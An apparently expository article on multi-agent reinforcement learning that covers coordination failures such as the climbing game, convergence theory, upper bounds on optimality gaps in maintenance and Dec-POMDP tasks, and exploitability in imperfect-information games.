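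A centralised critic solves part of the problem, since it can learn that left is worth 10 when the partner takes one action and 0 when it takes the other. But each agent still has to choose without knowing its partner's action, and its best choice depends on the partner's current policy.

### The climbing game

In the climbing game, introduced in 1998, agent A picks a row of a payoff table and agent B picks a column at the same time. Both receive the same payoff.

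| | B: first | B: second | B: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: first** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A: second** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **A: third** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

At the start of training, both agents act roughly at random. Against a partner who picks each action equally often, A's three actions average −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, and B's average −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore prefer their third action, and together they earn 5. Once B reliably plays its third action, A does better with its second, which raises the payoff to 6. B then does best with its own second action, which raises the payoff to 7. They stop there because neither agent can improve the payoff by changing its action alone. If either switched to its first action, the payoff would drop to −30. Switching to the third action would lower it to 0 if A switched and to 6 if B did.

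To get from 7 to 11, both agents have to switch together, because neither gains by switching alone. If B mixes only its first and second actions, A's first action is the best response only when B plays its own first action more than 73 per cent of the time.

Bhustali and colleagues call the outcome worth 11 a shadowed equilibrium, because an agent that deviates from it alone loses more reward than one that deviates alone from a safer but worse outcome. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call the learning failure relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent adapts to the poor behaviour of partners that are still learning. They traced a simple learning rule on this game from a random start. After one update, it put most of the probability on a suboptimal outcome, and after ten it had settled on the outcome worth 7.

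Both groups also tested full-scale algorithms on 25 repetitions of the game, where the best possible return is 275. Several of these algorithms build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely if they did better than expected and limits how far one update can move the policy. MAPPO is its common multi-agent form, with a centralised critic. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, MAPPO scored 175, or 7 per round, as did HAPPO, which updates the agents one after another. A related method, HATRPO, scored 150. Its theory guarantees that the expected return never falls from one update to the next, but agents that stay at 7 per round forever also meet that guarantee.

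Bhustali and colleagues trained each algorithm on the climbing game 30 times, for 2.5 million steps per run. They scored each run by its best checkpoint, so a low score can't result from stopping training at an unlucky moment. Two fully centralised learners, which choose the pair of actions jointly, consistently reached 275. DCMAC, which gives both agents all the available information but has each draw its action independently, consistently scored 175. The game has no observations to share, so missing information can't explain the difference. Bhustali and colleagues suggest that it comes from choosing the two actions independently.

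One remedy is optimism. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its expected return. They usually compare each result with the average and make actions with below-average results less likely. Zhao and colleagues set those negative comparisons to zero, so an action no longer becomes less likely because the partner spoiled its result. Their version of MAPPO reached 275, while two general methods for improving exploration stayed at 175, so more varied experimentation was not enough.

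Optimism can lead a learner to favour the worse action when rewards are random. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 3, and another gives 20 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2. If the learner starts by picking each half the time, its average reward is 2.5. The first action beats that by 0.5 every time, while the second beats it by 17.5 one time in ten. An optimistic learner ignores the losses, so it sees an average gain of 1.75 from the second action against 0.5 from the first, and moves towards the second. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave random rewards to later work.

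### Learning in circles

A single agent that takes small enough steps up its own expected return can't cycle, because it would have to lose return to get back to where it started. The same holds for a team, since all its members are improving the same expected return. When agents have different goals, one agent's step may undo another's gain, and no single quantity has to keep improving.

Learning can easily fail to end at an optimum in linear quadratic games, a standard model in control engineering. The state z is a list of numbers, such as how far several temperatures are from their targets. At each step, two controllers apply controls u₁ and u₂, and the next state is Az + B₁u₁ + B₂u₂, where A, B₁ and B₂ are fixed matrices. Each controller uses a rule u = −Kz and adjusts the numbers in its K to lower its own cost, which adds up squared deviations and squared control effort. With one controller,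 policy gradient finds the optimum. For two controllers with exactly opposed goals, Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi (2019) proved in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* that if one leads with a suitable form of gradient step and the other follows, they converge to the Nash equilibrium from any appropriate starting point.

When agents' goals partly conflict, learning may not end at an optimum. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) proved in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* that the only points in such games where both players' gradients vanish are Nash equilibria, so learning can't come to rest anywhere else. But in some games the equilibrium is a saddle point, which attracts the pair of policies from some directions and repels it in others. The nearby starting points that lead to the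 equilibrium then have zero volume, like a line drawn on a plane, so a random start will almost surely miss them.

Mazumdar and colleagues looked for such games by drawing 1,000 random matrices A for each of many settings. The share of games with a repelling equilibrium ranged from zero to about 25 per cent, depending on the setting. It was always at least 5 per cent in one group of settings and always zero in another. These percentages depend on the sampling method, so they aren't estimates for real control systems, but they show that the failures are not confined to carefully constructed cases.

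They then ran policy gradient on two of the games, starting close to the equilibrium. In both, the players moved away and ended up repeating a cycle. For the first game, the reported figures imply that a small displacement in the worst direction grows by about 1 per cent per update and doubles in about 66 updates. Smaller steps would slow this growth but not reverse it. The average policies over the cycle also missed the equilibrium, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, where some simple learning rules cycle but their average play matches the equilibrium.

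### Could a better learning rule always reach equilibrium?

A learning rule is uncoupled if each player adjusts its behaviour using its own payoffs, without knowing the other players'. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule based only on current play converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game. The theorem does not cover rules that search at random. It also does not apply to teams, because team members share the same payoffs, so each member that knows its own also knows the others'.

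A theorem from 2023 covers coupled rules as well. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that, for a certain game with three actions per player, no rule converges to exactly the set of Nash equilibria. But that game is degenerate, meaning that it relies on numerical coincidences that almost any small change to the payoffs would remove. The theorem also uses a very demanding definition of convergence.

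Without these conditions, it is easy to describe a rule that always works, which is to pick one of the game's equilibria and move straight towards it. The difficulty is computing which direction to move first. Biggar and colleagues proved that a computer can quickly find any equilibrium on a given line, so a fast way to compute this direction would also give a fast way to find an equilibrium, which is a PPAD-complete problem. A more elaborate rule, which divides the space of strategies into regions with an equilibrium in each, has a similar difficulty.

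They conjecture that, in general, if some rule has quickly computable steps and converges in every game, then every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. The known hardness of finding equilibria doesn't settle this, because the rule might take exponentially many steps. They proved a weaker version, in which the rule also has a quickly computable measure of progress that improves at every step. Such a rule would make PPAD equal to a smaller class called CLS, and few theorists believe the two are equal. They also showed that any proof based only on the rule's outputs at chosen points, without examining how the rule works, is unlikely to succeed.

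These results concern learning rules that work for every game, so ordinary gradient steps may still converge in a particular game. The results matter even less for a team, because its members can reach an equilibrium that gives them a reward of 7 when 11 was possible.

### Values and policies that can't express the solution

If ten agents can each wait, inspect or repair, a network that scores every joint action needs 59,049 outputs. Value factorisation needs only 30, because it scores each agent's actions separately and then combines the scores. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the scores up. QMIX, a more flexible method, combines them with a learned function that never falls when one agent's score rises. With either method, the agents maximise the combined score if each picks its own highest-scoring action.

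But the combined score may be wrong. Bhustali and colleagues analysed a one-step maintenance game and found that both kinds of factorisation can give suboptimal results when a system has redundancy, meaning it can keep working after some parts fail. In a version with made-up costs, two pumps have broken down and the plant needs only one. A repair costs 1, and having no working pump costs 5.

| | B waits | B repairs |
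|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | −5 | −1 |
| **A repairs** | −1 | −2 |

The best plan is for exactly one agent to repair. Suppose VDN trains on all four outcomes equally often and finds the closest additive fit. It estimates −3.75 if both wait, −2.25 if one repairs and −0.75 if both do, so both agents repair, at a cost of 2 instead of 1. QMIX can't represent the table either. Its function only rises with A's score, so it must rank A's actions the same way whatever B does, but A should repair if B waits and wait if B repairs. QMIX's closest fit also makes both agents repair.

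The policies "A repairs" and "B waits" are still available to both methods, and training might find them, depending on which combinations the agents happen to try. For example, if the agents rarely try "A waits, B repairs", an additive fit to the other three outcomes ranks the plan "A repairs, B waits" first.

Bhustali and colleagues calculate the cost of system failure as a fixed penalty times the probability of failure, which helps to explain why redundancy matters. Suppose two components fail independently with small probabilities p and q. A system that needs both fails with probability p + q − pq, which is close to p + q, so additive scores are a good approximation. A system that needs only one of them fails with probability pq, so the benefit of repairing one component depends on the condition of the other. The agents in their experiments also lost more as redundancy increased.

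Sometimes the policy class excludes the optimum. To save computation, programmers often let all agents share one network. If the two pump agents also receive identical inputs, they must choose repair with the same probability. Their expected cost is then lowest, at 1.8, when each repairs with probability 0.8. The shared networks that Bhustali and colleagues tested avoid this by also taking the agent's number as an input, so agents can learn different roles.

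### When convergence to the optimum is provable

In *Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhao, Yang and colleagues proved that a version of multi-agent PPO converges to the team optimum when every agent sees the state. The agents choose actions in a fixed order, and each agent's policy takes into account the actions already chosen.

In the climbing game, this means that B learns a separate response to each of A's actions, answering first with first, second with second and third with third. Initially, A still leans towards its third action because B responds at random. As B improves, the average payoffs of A's actions approach 11, 7 and 5, and A switches to its first. This works only if A keeps trying its first action often enough for B to learn the right response. The theorem accounts for this with terms that compare how often the optimal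 policy and the current policy reach each situation. If the current policy almost never reaches a situation that the optimal policy reaches often, the guarantee becomes very weak.

If every update is ideal, the gap to the optimum after K iterations shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving the gap takes four times as many iterations. With two agents, three actions each, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the return can be at most 10, and getting within 1 of the optimal return takes about 44,000 iterations, ignoring constants. If the policies can't closely match the ideal updates, part of the gap may remain however long training continues.

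Common MAPPO code differs from this algorithm in almost every respect:

| | Algorithm in the theorem | Common MAPPO code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing actions | In order, knowing the earlier agents' actions | All at once |
| Updating policies | One agent after another | All agents together |
| Form of policy | Log-linear in fixed features | Neural network |
| Limit on each update | Penalty for moving away from the old policy | Clipping of changes in action probabilities |
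| Policy kept at the end | One picked at random from the whole run | Usually the last or the best |

Having the agents choose in order is the change that matters most in the climbing game. This need not require communication after training, because B can work out what A will do if the final policies are deterministic and all agents see the same state. B can't do this when agents have different partial observations, as in most Dec-POMDPs.

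*Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) describes a method that starts from a base policy and improves it one agent at a time. The first agent picks its best action, assuming the others will follow the base policy. The second does the same, knowing the first agent's new choice, and so on. With ten agents and five actions each, this takes 50 evaluations per state, compared with 9.8 million to compare all joint actions. The result is never worse than the base policy, but taking turns isn't enough on its own to guarantee this. The guarantee also assumes that the agents share the state, communicate their choices and evaluate them accurately.

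Repeating this process leads towards a policy that is optimal agent by agent, meaning that no agent can improve it alone. In the climbing game, the outcome with a reward of 7 qualifies. If B keeps to its second action, A's three actions give rewards of −30, 7 and 0, so A keeps to its second action too. In the ordered PPO algorithm, by contrast, A's estimates account for B's response to A's action. Bertsekas thought a base policy was unlikely to be optimal agent by agent already, since people usually start from a simple rule of thumb. That is reasonable for a single round of improvement, but repeated rounds lead to such policies.

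Independent policy gradient has a similar limit, because the equilibrium it finds may be the one worth 7. Mao, Yang and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that it finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in Markov potential games. In these games, one function tracks every agent's gain from changing its own policy. Teams are a special case in which that function is the shared return. The number of episodes needed grows like 1/ε to the power 4.5, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 23 times as many episodes.

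For games with mixed interests, Mao and colleagues studied V-learning, which finds an approximate CCE. Each agent keeps a value estimate for every state and learns only from its own actions and rewards. To limit the effects of non-stationarity, their version divides learning into stages. An agent updates its estimate for a state only at the end of a stage, then restarts its process for choosing actions there. The number of episodes needed grows polynomially with the number of states, the number of steps and the largest number of actions any agent has, but doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents.

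The guarantee assumes that the states fit in a table and that every agent sees them. Yorulmaz and colleagues explain that, to play the equilibrium, the agents must draw a common random number that selects a point in their learning history. Most people instead save each agent's last network, which gives a different policy that the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Learning with no shared information

Yorulmaz and colleagues studied agents that learn without communicating, sharing random numbers or seeing one another's policies. For games of H steps, they proved that play over T episodes, taken as a whole, comes within about T^(−3/(3H+1)) of a coarse correlated equilibrium.

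This becomes very slow as games get longer. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of ε in a game of H steps takes about (1/ε)^(H + 1/3) episodes, so for an error of 0.1 each extra step multiplies the number by ten. A game of two steps needs about 215 episodes and a game of ten steps about 2 × 10¹⁰. By comparison, Bhustali and colleagues trained their PPO-based maintenance agents for 20 million steps, or 400,000 episodes of 50 steps. With the constants included, the full formula gives more than 10⁵⁶ episodes for a ten-step game with two players and two actions each.

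Part of the reason is how the algorithm keeps each agent's problem stable. An agent's early actions in an episode affect which states all the agents reach later, so policies for early steps have to change slowly while those for later steps adapt. In the ten-step example with 2 × 10¹⁰ episodes, the learning rate for the first step is a billion times smaller than for the last. The main theorem also assumes that after each episode every agent learns the exact value of each of its actions in every state. A second version estimates these values from experience, but it requires the agents to reach every state reasonably often.

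The episode counts are proven upper limits, so the algorithm may need far fewer episodes on a particular game. But some of the slowness is probably unavoidable. Yorulmaz and colleagues showed that if PPAD-ETH holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find accurate CCEs of the kind that this independent learning produces, which mix a limited number of policies under which the agents act independently. For discounted games, their own method takes quasipolynomial time. This result doesn't rule out the faster algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues, because its agents share randomness.

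## Measuring the gap to the best achievable result

We can show that a trained policy is nearly optimal, without a theorem about its training, by comparing the return it earns with an upper bound that no policy can exceed. This method suits teams best because all their members share one return.

### A return and an upper bound

Let V be the tested policy's expected return, V* the team optimum and U the upper bound. No policy beats the best one, so:

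V ≤ V* ≤ U

The optimality gap, V* − V, is therefore at most U − V, which one can calculate without knowing V*.

Suppose a policy averages 92 in simulation, with a margin of error of 1, and a solver proves that no joint policy can earn more than 100. Unless the simulations were unusually lucky, the policy earns at least 91, which is at least 91 per cent of the optimum. This argument doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, so it would also work for one written by hand.

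If the best available upper bound were 150, we would know only that the same policy earns at least 61 per cent of the optimum. The optimum might be 92, in which case the policy is optimal, or it might be as high as 150. More simulations wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the bound. Finding another policy that earns 130 would show that the first one was poor, while lowering the bound to 95 would show that it was good.

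Such percentages depend on which return is treated as zero. In a standard test problem, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and then choose a door to open. For a 100-step version, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, report that the best known policy earns 170.9 and that the upper bound is 206.4, so the policy earns at least about 83 per cent of the optimum. Agents that act at random earn −4,622, and measured from there, the policy covers more than 99 per cent of the distance to the bound. Both percentages are correct, so a reader needs to know which zero point a study uses.

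An upper bound may also be wrong, since it comes from a computer program. A single policy that earns more than the bound refutes it. Koops and colleagues found policies that exceeded some of the bounds from an earlier solver.

### Bounds from extra information

On a small problem, an exact solver may find V*. On larger problems, researchers usually remove a restriction, solve the resulting easier problem, and use its optimum as an upper bound on V*. For teams, the restriction removed is normally a limit on what the agents know. Extra information can't lower the best achievable return, because agents can ignore it.

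But the bound may be far too high. In the earlier coin game, letting both agents see the coin gives a bound of 10, twice the best average the real team can achieve, so a perfect policy would appear to reach only half of the optimum.

*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves that assuming the agents have less information gives a tighter upper bound on the best achievable result. The loosest of its bounds assumes that every agent sees the full state. A tighter one assumes that the agents pool their observations immediately, as they would under a central controller. The bound is tighter still if they pool their observations one step late.

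Delay has a similar effect with a single agent. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the system is in one of two states with equal probability. The agent can guess the state, which earns 1 if the guess is right and ends the episode either way. It can also wait, in which case the state switches with probability 0.2 and the agent learns nothing. Waiting doesn't improve the guess, so the best expected return is 0.5. The table shows what happens to the bound if the agent does receive information about the state.

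| When the agent learns the state | Upper bound | Bound for γ = 0.95 | Apparent score of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | γ | 0.95 | 53% |
| One step late | 0.8γ | 0.76 | 66% |
| Two steps late | 0.68γ² | 0.61 | 81% |

With a delay of one step, the agent waits, learns the system's previous state, and guesses that state, which is still correct 80 per cent of the time. With a delay of two steps, it does the same after waiting twice and is correct 68 per cent of the time. All three relaxed problems are useful only for the bound, because they make waiting look better than guessing and a policy copied from them would be bad.

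SARSOP, a widely used solver for single-agent problems with hidden states, computes a policy together with an upper bound on the optimal return. It works with beliefs, which assign a probability to each possible state. Its lower bound is the return that the best of its stored plans would earn from a given belief. Its upper bound relies on a mixture of two beliefs being worth no more than the weighted average of their values, because an agent that knew which of the two applied could do at least as well. Upper bounds at a few beliefs therefore limit the value of all the beliefs between them. SARSOP raises the lower bound and reduces the upper bound by exploring the beliefs that good policies are likely to reach, and it has found the optimum if the two bounds meet.

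The upper bound is often harder to find, since it has to hold for every possible policy. SARSOP traditionally starts from a bound based on a one-step delay. When Krale and colleagues started it from bounds based on a two-step delay, it closed the gap faster on a wide range of test problems.

A planner can sometimes identify the best action without knowing its exact value. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that computes a range for each available action's value. The upper end assumes the agent will see the full state at some later steps, and the lower end assumes it will ignore its observations at some later steps. If one action's lower end is above every other action's upper end, that action is optimal. If the ranges overlap, the method simplifies less of the problem and tries again.

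### Longer tasks and larger teams

For teams that act over many steps, the bound from full observation is easy to compute but loose, while the bound from pooled observations involves too many possible beliefs to consider. Koops and colleagues compromise by revealing the state periodically. Their method splits a 100-step task into blocks of, say, five steps. Within a block, each agent acts only on its own observations, as in the real problem. All the agents then learn the state before starting the next block, so the solver never has to plan for histories longer than a block. To tighten the bound, the method reveals the state one step late, so the agents have to choose one joint action without it.

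Longer blocks usually give tighter bounds, but in a task with two Mars rovers, blocks of three steps gave a tighter bound than blocks of five. Blocks of six gave the tightest bound of the three. Koops and colleagues attribute this to the timing of events in the task, since at some moments the agents learn little new from the state.

A separate search for good policies considers only each agent's last few observations and discards unpromising candidates. The next table compares the best known policies with the best known bounds, some of which come from other methods.

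| Task | Steps | Best known return | Best upper bound | Guaranteed share of the optimum | Share with the full-observation bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots pushing boxes | 100 | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| Two Mars rovers | 100 | 249.9 | 265.7 | 94.1% | 86.5% |
| Two robots meeting on a grid | 50 | 40.49 | 47.21 | 85.8% | 83.0% |

The box-pushing policy is almost certainly good enough for any practical purpose. The bound also makes small improvements easier to judge. The new policy earned only half a per cent more than the previous best policy, which earned 2,420.3, but this closed 40 per cent of the gap to the bound.

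The grid result is less conclusive, as the policy may be anywhere from optimal to 14 per cent below the optimum. For a seven-step version, Koops and colleagues computed an exact optimum of 4.474, while assuming full observation gave an upper bound of 5.81. Measured against that bound, an optimal policy would reach only 77 per cent. The looseness of the bound therefore plausibly explains much of the gap at 50 steps too, but the seven-step result doesn't prove it.

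Systems with more agents need a different relaxation. Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki (2015), in *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning*, divided large systems into small groups of agents and assumed for each group that the rest of the system would always do whatever helped that group most. One of their examples is a row of burning houses with a firefighter between each pair of neighbouring houses, who can go left or right at every step. If the solver splits the row into two groups at firefighter 3, it assumes in both calculations that this firefighter comes to help, and so can count the same person at two houses at once.

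If each house's reward belongs to exactly one group, the sum of the groups' best returns is an upper bound for the whole row. This is because each group's best return is calculated without the compromises between groups that the best joint policy has to make.

Oliehoek and colleagues tested policies for 50 to 250 radio stations that should avoid transmitting at the same time as their neighbours. The penalty (the negative of the return) was at most 6 per cent above the bound. With 50 stations, the measured return was −71.99, slightly above the upper bound of −72.00. This must be a sampling or rounding error, because no policy can beat a correct bound. For rows of up to 700 firefighters, the penalty was typically 1.4 to 1.7 times the bound, and they leave open whether the policies are poor or the bound is loose. Before their work, the only available bound for this problem was a penalty of zero.

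The firefighting bound is looser because help from a neighbour matters more in that task. Two firefighters at the same house always put the fire out, so assuming that someone will come raises the bound a lot. When Oliehoek and colleagues made joint firefighting less effective, the overestimate shrank. Using larger groups also tightened the bound but was slow to compute. The tightest bound for a group of five took 45 minutes, compared with about three seconds for a bound with full observation. The tasks lasted only three or four steps, so the results show that such bounds can cover many agents, but not that they can also cover long periods.

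### A maintenance experiment with a computed reference

Bhustali and colleagues designed their maintenance systems to be small enough for SARSOP, so that they could compare learned policies with something close to the optimum. Each system has four components, each with its own agent. A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and at every step its agent can do nothing, inspect it or repair it. Repairs cost 30 to 90. Inspections cost 3 to 8 and are sometimes wrong. Sending out a crew adds a fixed cost of 4. The agents also share a penalty of 750 times the probability that the whole system fails.

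The four systems differ only in how many components have to work. A series system needs all four, while a parallel system needs one and so has the most redundancy. For SARSOP, each system was framed as a problem for one central controller with access to all the agents' observations.

Bhustali and colleagues trained nine algorithms ten times each on every system and estimated the cost of the policies from 100,000 simulations. Two algorithms choose all four actions jointly. In the other seven, each agent chooses its own action. The mean gaps below cover the best training run of each of these seven.

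| Components that must work | Cost of SARSOP's policy | Mean gap of the seven | Smallest gap of the seven | Gap of the tuned heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (series) | 747.54 | 0.3% | −0.1% | 22% |
| 3 | 303.93 | 2.2% | 1.7% | 18% |
| 2 | 138.59 | 5.6% | 4.1% | 15% |
| 1 (parallel) | 50.41 | 10.3% | 6.3% | 39% |

The gap grows steadily with redundancy. The same pattern appeared in systems with two or three components, and in variants without the crew charge or with half the failure penalty. In the parallel system, SARSOP's policy maintains the two components that are cheapest to repair and lets the others fail. The best of the seven policies for that system came from an algorithm with a centralised critic and separate actors. It also maintains only those two, but it never inspects them and repairs each one every five steps.

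The percentages grow partly because the reference cost falls. In absolute terms, the seven policies cost on average 2.0 more than SARSOP's in the series system, 6.6 and 7.8 more in the two intermediate systems, and 5.2 more in the parallel system. Some redundancy clearly increases the agents' losses, but from the second intermediate system to the parallel one, the loss fell by a third while the percentage nearly doubled.

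The figures are also averages of best runs, so a typical run did worse. The algorithm that produced the 6.3 per cent result had an average gap of about 11 per cent over its ten runs. Two runs of another algorithm produced policies that cost more than four times as much as the reference.

SARSOP's policy may not be optimal either, because the solver's bounds had not met after 48 hours on each system. In the parallel system, its lower bound on the cost, which Bhustali and colleagues call approximate, was 43.67, so the centralised optimum lies between 43.67 and 50.41. The best of the seven policies, at 53.58, therefore costs between 6.3 and 23 per cent more than the optimum, and the gap may be considerably larger than the reported one. In the series system, the lower bound was 727.36, which puts the best learned policy within 3 per cent of the optimum whatever the optimum's exact value, so the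 near-optimal results there are well supported.

### Separate information or poor learning?

A gap to a centralised reference has two possible causes. The agents may have learned badly, or they may lack information that the central controller has. Let C be the cost of the learned policy, C_team the lowest cost the agents could achieve with their own observations, and C_central the lowest cost for a central controller. Then:

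C − C_central = (C − C_team) + (C_team − C_central)

Better training can reduce only C − C_team. To reduce C_team − C_central, the agents would need more information, for example through a communication link. For an optimal pair in the coin game, the whole gap comes from missing information.

Bhustali and colleagues acknowledge both causes but don't compute C_team, though their results limit what its value could be. One of the seven algorithms, DCMAC, gives every agent all the information, so its agents could in principle copy the central controller's policy exactly. But its best policy for the parallel system had a gap of 6.8 per cent, which must come from learning.

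The policy with the 6.3 per cent gap uses only what each agent knows about its own component, so a team with separate information can get at least that close to the reference. The worst of the seven, a value factorisation method with a gap of 15.4 per cent, had the same information, so at least nine percentage points of its gap come from poor learning. The remaining 6.3 points could come from poor learning or from the agents' separate information. Separating the two causes would require a solver that computes bounds for the team problem itself.

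*Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) presents a planning method that estimates a probability distribution over how much a team loses by acting on partial information. The designer can use this distribution to decide when the agents should communicate. However, the planner fixes its sequence of actions in advance, and the method was tested in simulation, on a fire-detection task.

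### From four components to a hundred

SARSOP could handle at most four components in this experiment. With three possible conditions each, four components have 81 joint states, while 100 have about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Bhustali and colleagues leave open how large the gap would be in such systems. Their results show that redundancy matters with two, three and four components, but three small sizes are too few to predict what happens at 100. A larger team has more ways to miscoordinate, but a large system may also consist of many nearly independent parts, so that most agents need to coordinate with only a few others.

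At that scale, researchers have mostly compared learned policies with heuristics. Leroy, Morato and colleagues (2023), in *IMP-MARL*, released a set of simulated maintenance problems with up to 100 agents, including an offshore wind farm. Their heuristic is to inspect a fixed number of components at regular intervals, starting with those most likely to have failed, and repair any found to be cracked. They tried every combination of interval and number of components on 500 simulated runs and kept the best. They trained seven learning methods, ten times each in most cases, and reported how much better or worse these did than the heuristic.

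Most learned policies beat the heuristic, some by a wide margin. Without a shared charge for sending out a crew, the advantage changed in the largest systems, and on the wind farm it shrank as the number of agents grew. With the charge, the advantage was smaller in systems with fewer than 50 agents, because the heuristic already groups its inspections, which saves on crew costs. In some systems, results varied widely between training runs, and some policies did worse than the heuristic.

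Beating a heuristic proves that the heuristic isn't optimal, but not how close the learned policy is to the optimum. If the heuristic has a cost of 100 and the learned policy has a cost of 80, the lowest possible cost might be 79 or 20. If the policy's advantage shrinks, the agents might be learning less well, or the heuristic might have come closer to the optimum.

The four-component experiment shows how misleading the comparison can be, since it includes both a heuristic and a better reference.

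| Components that must work | Saving of the best of the seven over the heuristic | Its gap to SARSOP's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (series) | 18% | −0.1% |
| 3 | 14% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 9% | 4.1% |
| 1 (parallel) | 24% | 6.3% |

The agents did best relative to the heuristic in the parallel system, but that is also where they did worst relative to SARSOP's policy. The heuristic is particularly weak in this system because it prioritizes the components most likely to have failed, whereas the best policies abandon the two expensive ones. It also repairs only after an inspection, so it can't produce the cheap schedule of regular repairs that one of the algorithms found. Bhustali and colleagues had tuned three of the heuristic's settings, but tuning can't produce a policy that the heuristic's rules don't allow.

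Heuristics are still a sensible comparison for an operator who uses one today and wants to know whether a learned policy would be cheaper. For claims about optimality, even a loose upper bound on the best achievable return would be more informative, and the structure of some large systems should make one possible. In Leroy and colleagues' wind farm, the total failure risk is the sum of the individual turbines' risks, and each turbine has two agents. Without the crew charge, a farm with 100 agents is therefore 50 separate two-agent problems. If the turbines are identical, 50 times the upper bound for one turbine is an upper bound for the whole farm. This bound still holds with the crew charge, because an extra cost can only lower the best achievable return, but it would be less tight.

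## Exploitability and the search for a worst-case opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy's exploitability is how far a worst-case opponent can push its expected return below the game's value, which is the expected return that equilibrium play guarantees. The value is the benchmark because a policy's return depends on the opponent, so there is no single best return to compare the policy with.

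### From rock-paper-scissors to a formula

Suppose a player chooses rock with probability 0.5, paper with probability 0.3 and scissors with probability 0.2. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a fifth of them, for an average of 0.3 per game. Always playing rock would earn the opponent −0.1, and always playing scissors −0.2. No mixture can do better than the best of the three, and the value of the game is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.3. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, and one who chooses all three equally often has 0.

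Results against other opponents can hide such a weakness. On average, the same player gains 0.1 per game against someone who always plays rock, gains 0.2 against someone who always plays scissors, and breaks even against a copy of itself.

In many games, the two sides have different roles, such as moving first or second. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, therefore average over both. If J(π₁, π₂) is the first player's expected return, the exploitability of the joint policy π = (π₁, π₂) is:

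expl(π) = ½ [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ]

The maximum is over every policy π₁′ the first player could use against π₂, and the minimum is over every policy π₂′ the second player could use against π₁. The formula gives the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays half the games in each role. If this average is 0, the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium.

Averaging over the roles cancels out any built-in advantage. Rudolph and colleagues study, among other games, a version of Hex on a 3 × 3 board in which the players can't see each other's moves. The first player can win it every time. A perfect policy therefore wins every game it plays first and loses every game it plays second against a perfect opponent, so its exploitability is 0.

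If players alternate roles in a game that pays 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an exploitability of 0.02 means that no opponent can expect to win more than 51 per cent of its games against the tested policy. Calculating exploitability does not require knowing the equilibrium, because it depends only on the best reply to that policy.

### Exact computation

To compute exploitability exactly, a program holds the policy fixed and solves the one-agent problem the opponent faces. If the game has hidden information, the program first calculates how likely chance and the fixed policy are to lead to each position. It then works backwards from the end of the game. At each information state, which is everything the opponent has observed so far, it uses those likelihoods to pick the action with the highest weighted average result over all the positions that fit the observations.

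Suppose the player has made a hidden mark, which is in the centre with probability 0.6 and in a corner with probability 0.4. The opponent can make a risky move or a safe one. The risky move wins if the mark is in the centre and loses if it's in the corner, so its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The safe move draws in both cases and has a value of 0, so the best response is the risky move.

Finding a worst-case opponent is much easier than finding an equilibrium, but the game has to be small enough for a program to go through all of it. Rudolph and colleagues released fast programs for five games: a form of liar's dice, and two variants each of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex with hidden moves. These games have between about 6 and 27 million information states, thousands of times as many as the miniature poker game that researchers often use instead. One calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.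 Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for any computer to go through.

Researchers can also build long games out of small ones. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) does this with small card games by making the players walk across a grid to carry out each decision. The agents have to learn long sequences of moves, but a program can translate their policies back into policies for the card game and compute the exploitability there. Researchers can therefore test training methods on longer tasks, although low exploitability in such a game doesn't guarantee low exploitability in a game like StarCraft.

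### Comparing training methods by exact exploitability

Exact scores can show whether training methods with better theoretical guarantees produce policies that are harder to beat. Because plain self-play may cycle, researchers have adapted several methods that provably approach an equilibrium when the policies fit in a table. Fictitious play repeatedly computes a best response to the average of all earlier policies. Double oracle computes a best response to an equilibrium mixture of the earlier policies. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) adjusts the choice in each information state according to how much better the other actions would have done.

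The deep-learning versions of these methods rely on neural networks and approximations. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that ordinary policy gradient methods could do just as well and had been poorly tuned in earlier comparisons. One possible reason is that games with hidden information need a larger bonus for random play than single-agent problems usually do.

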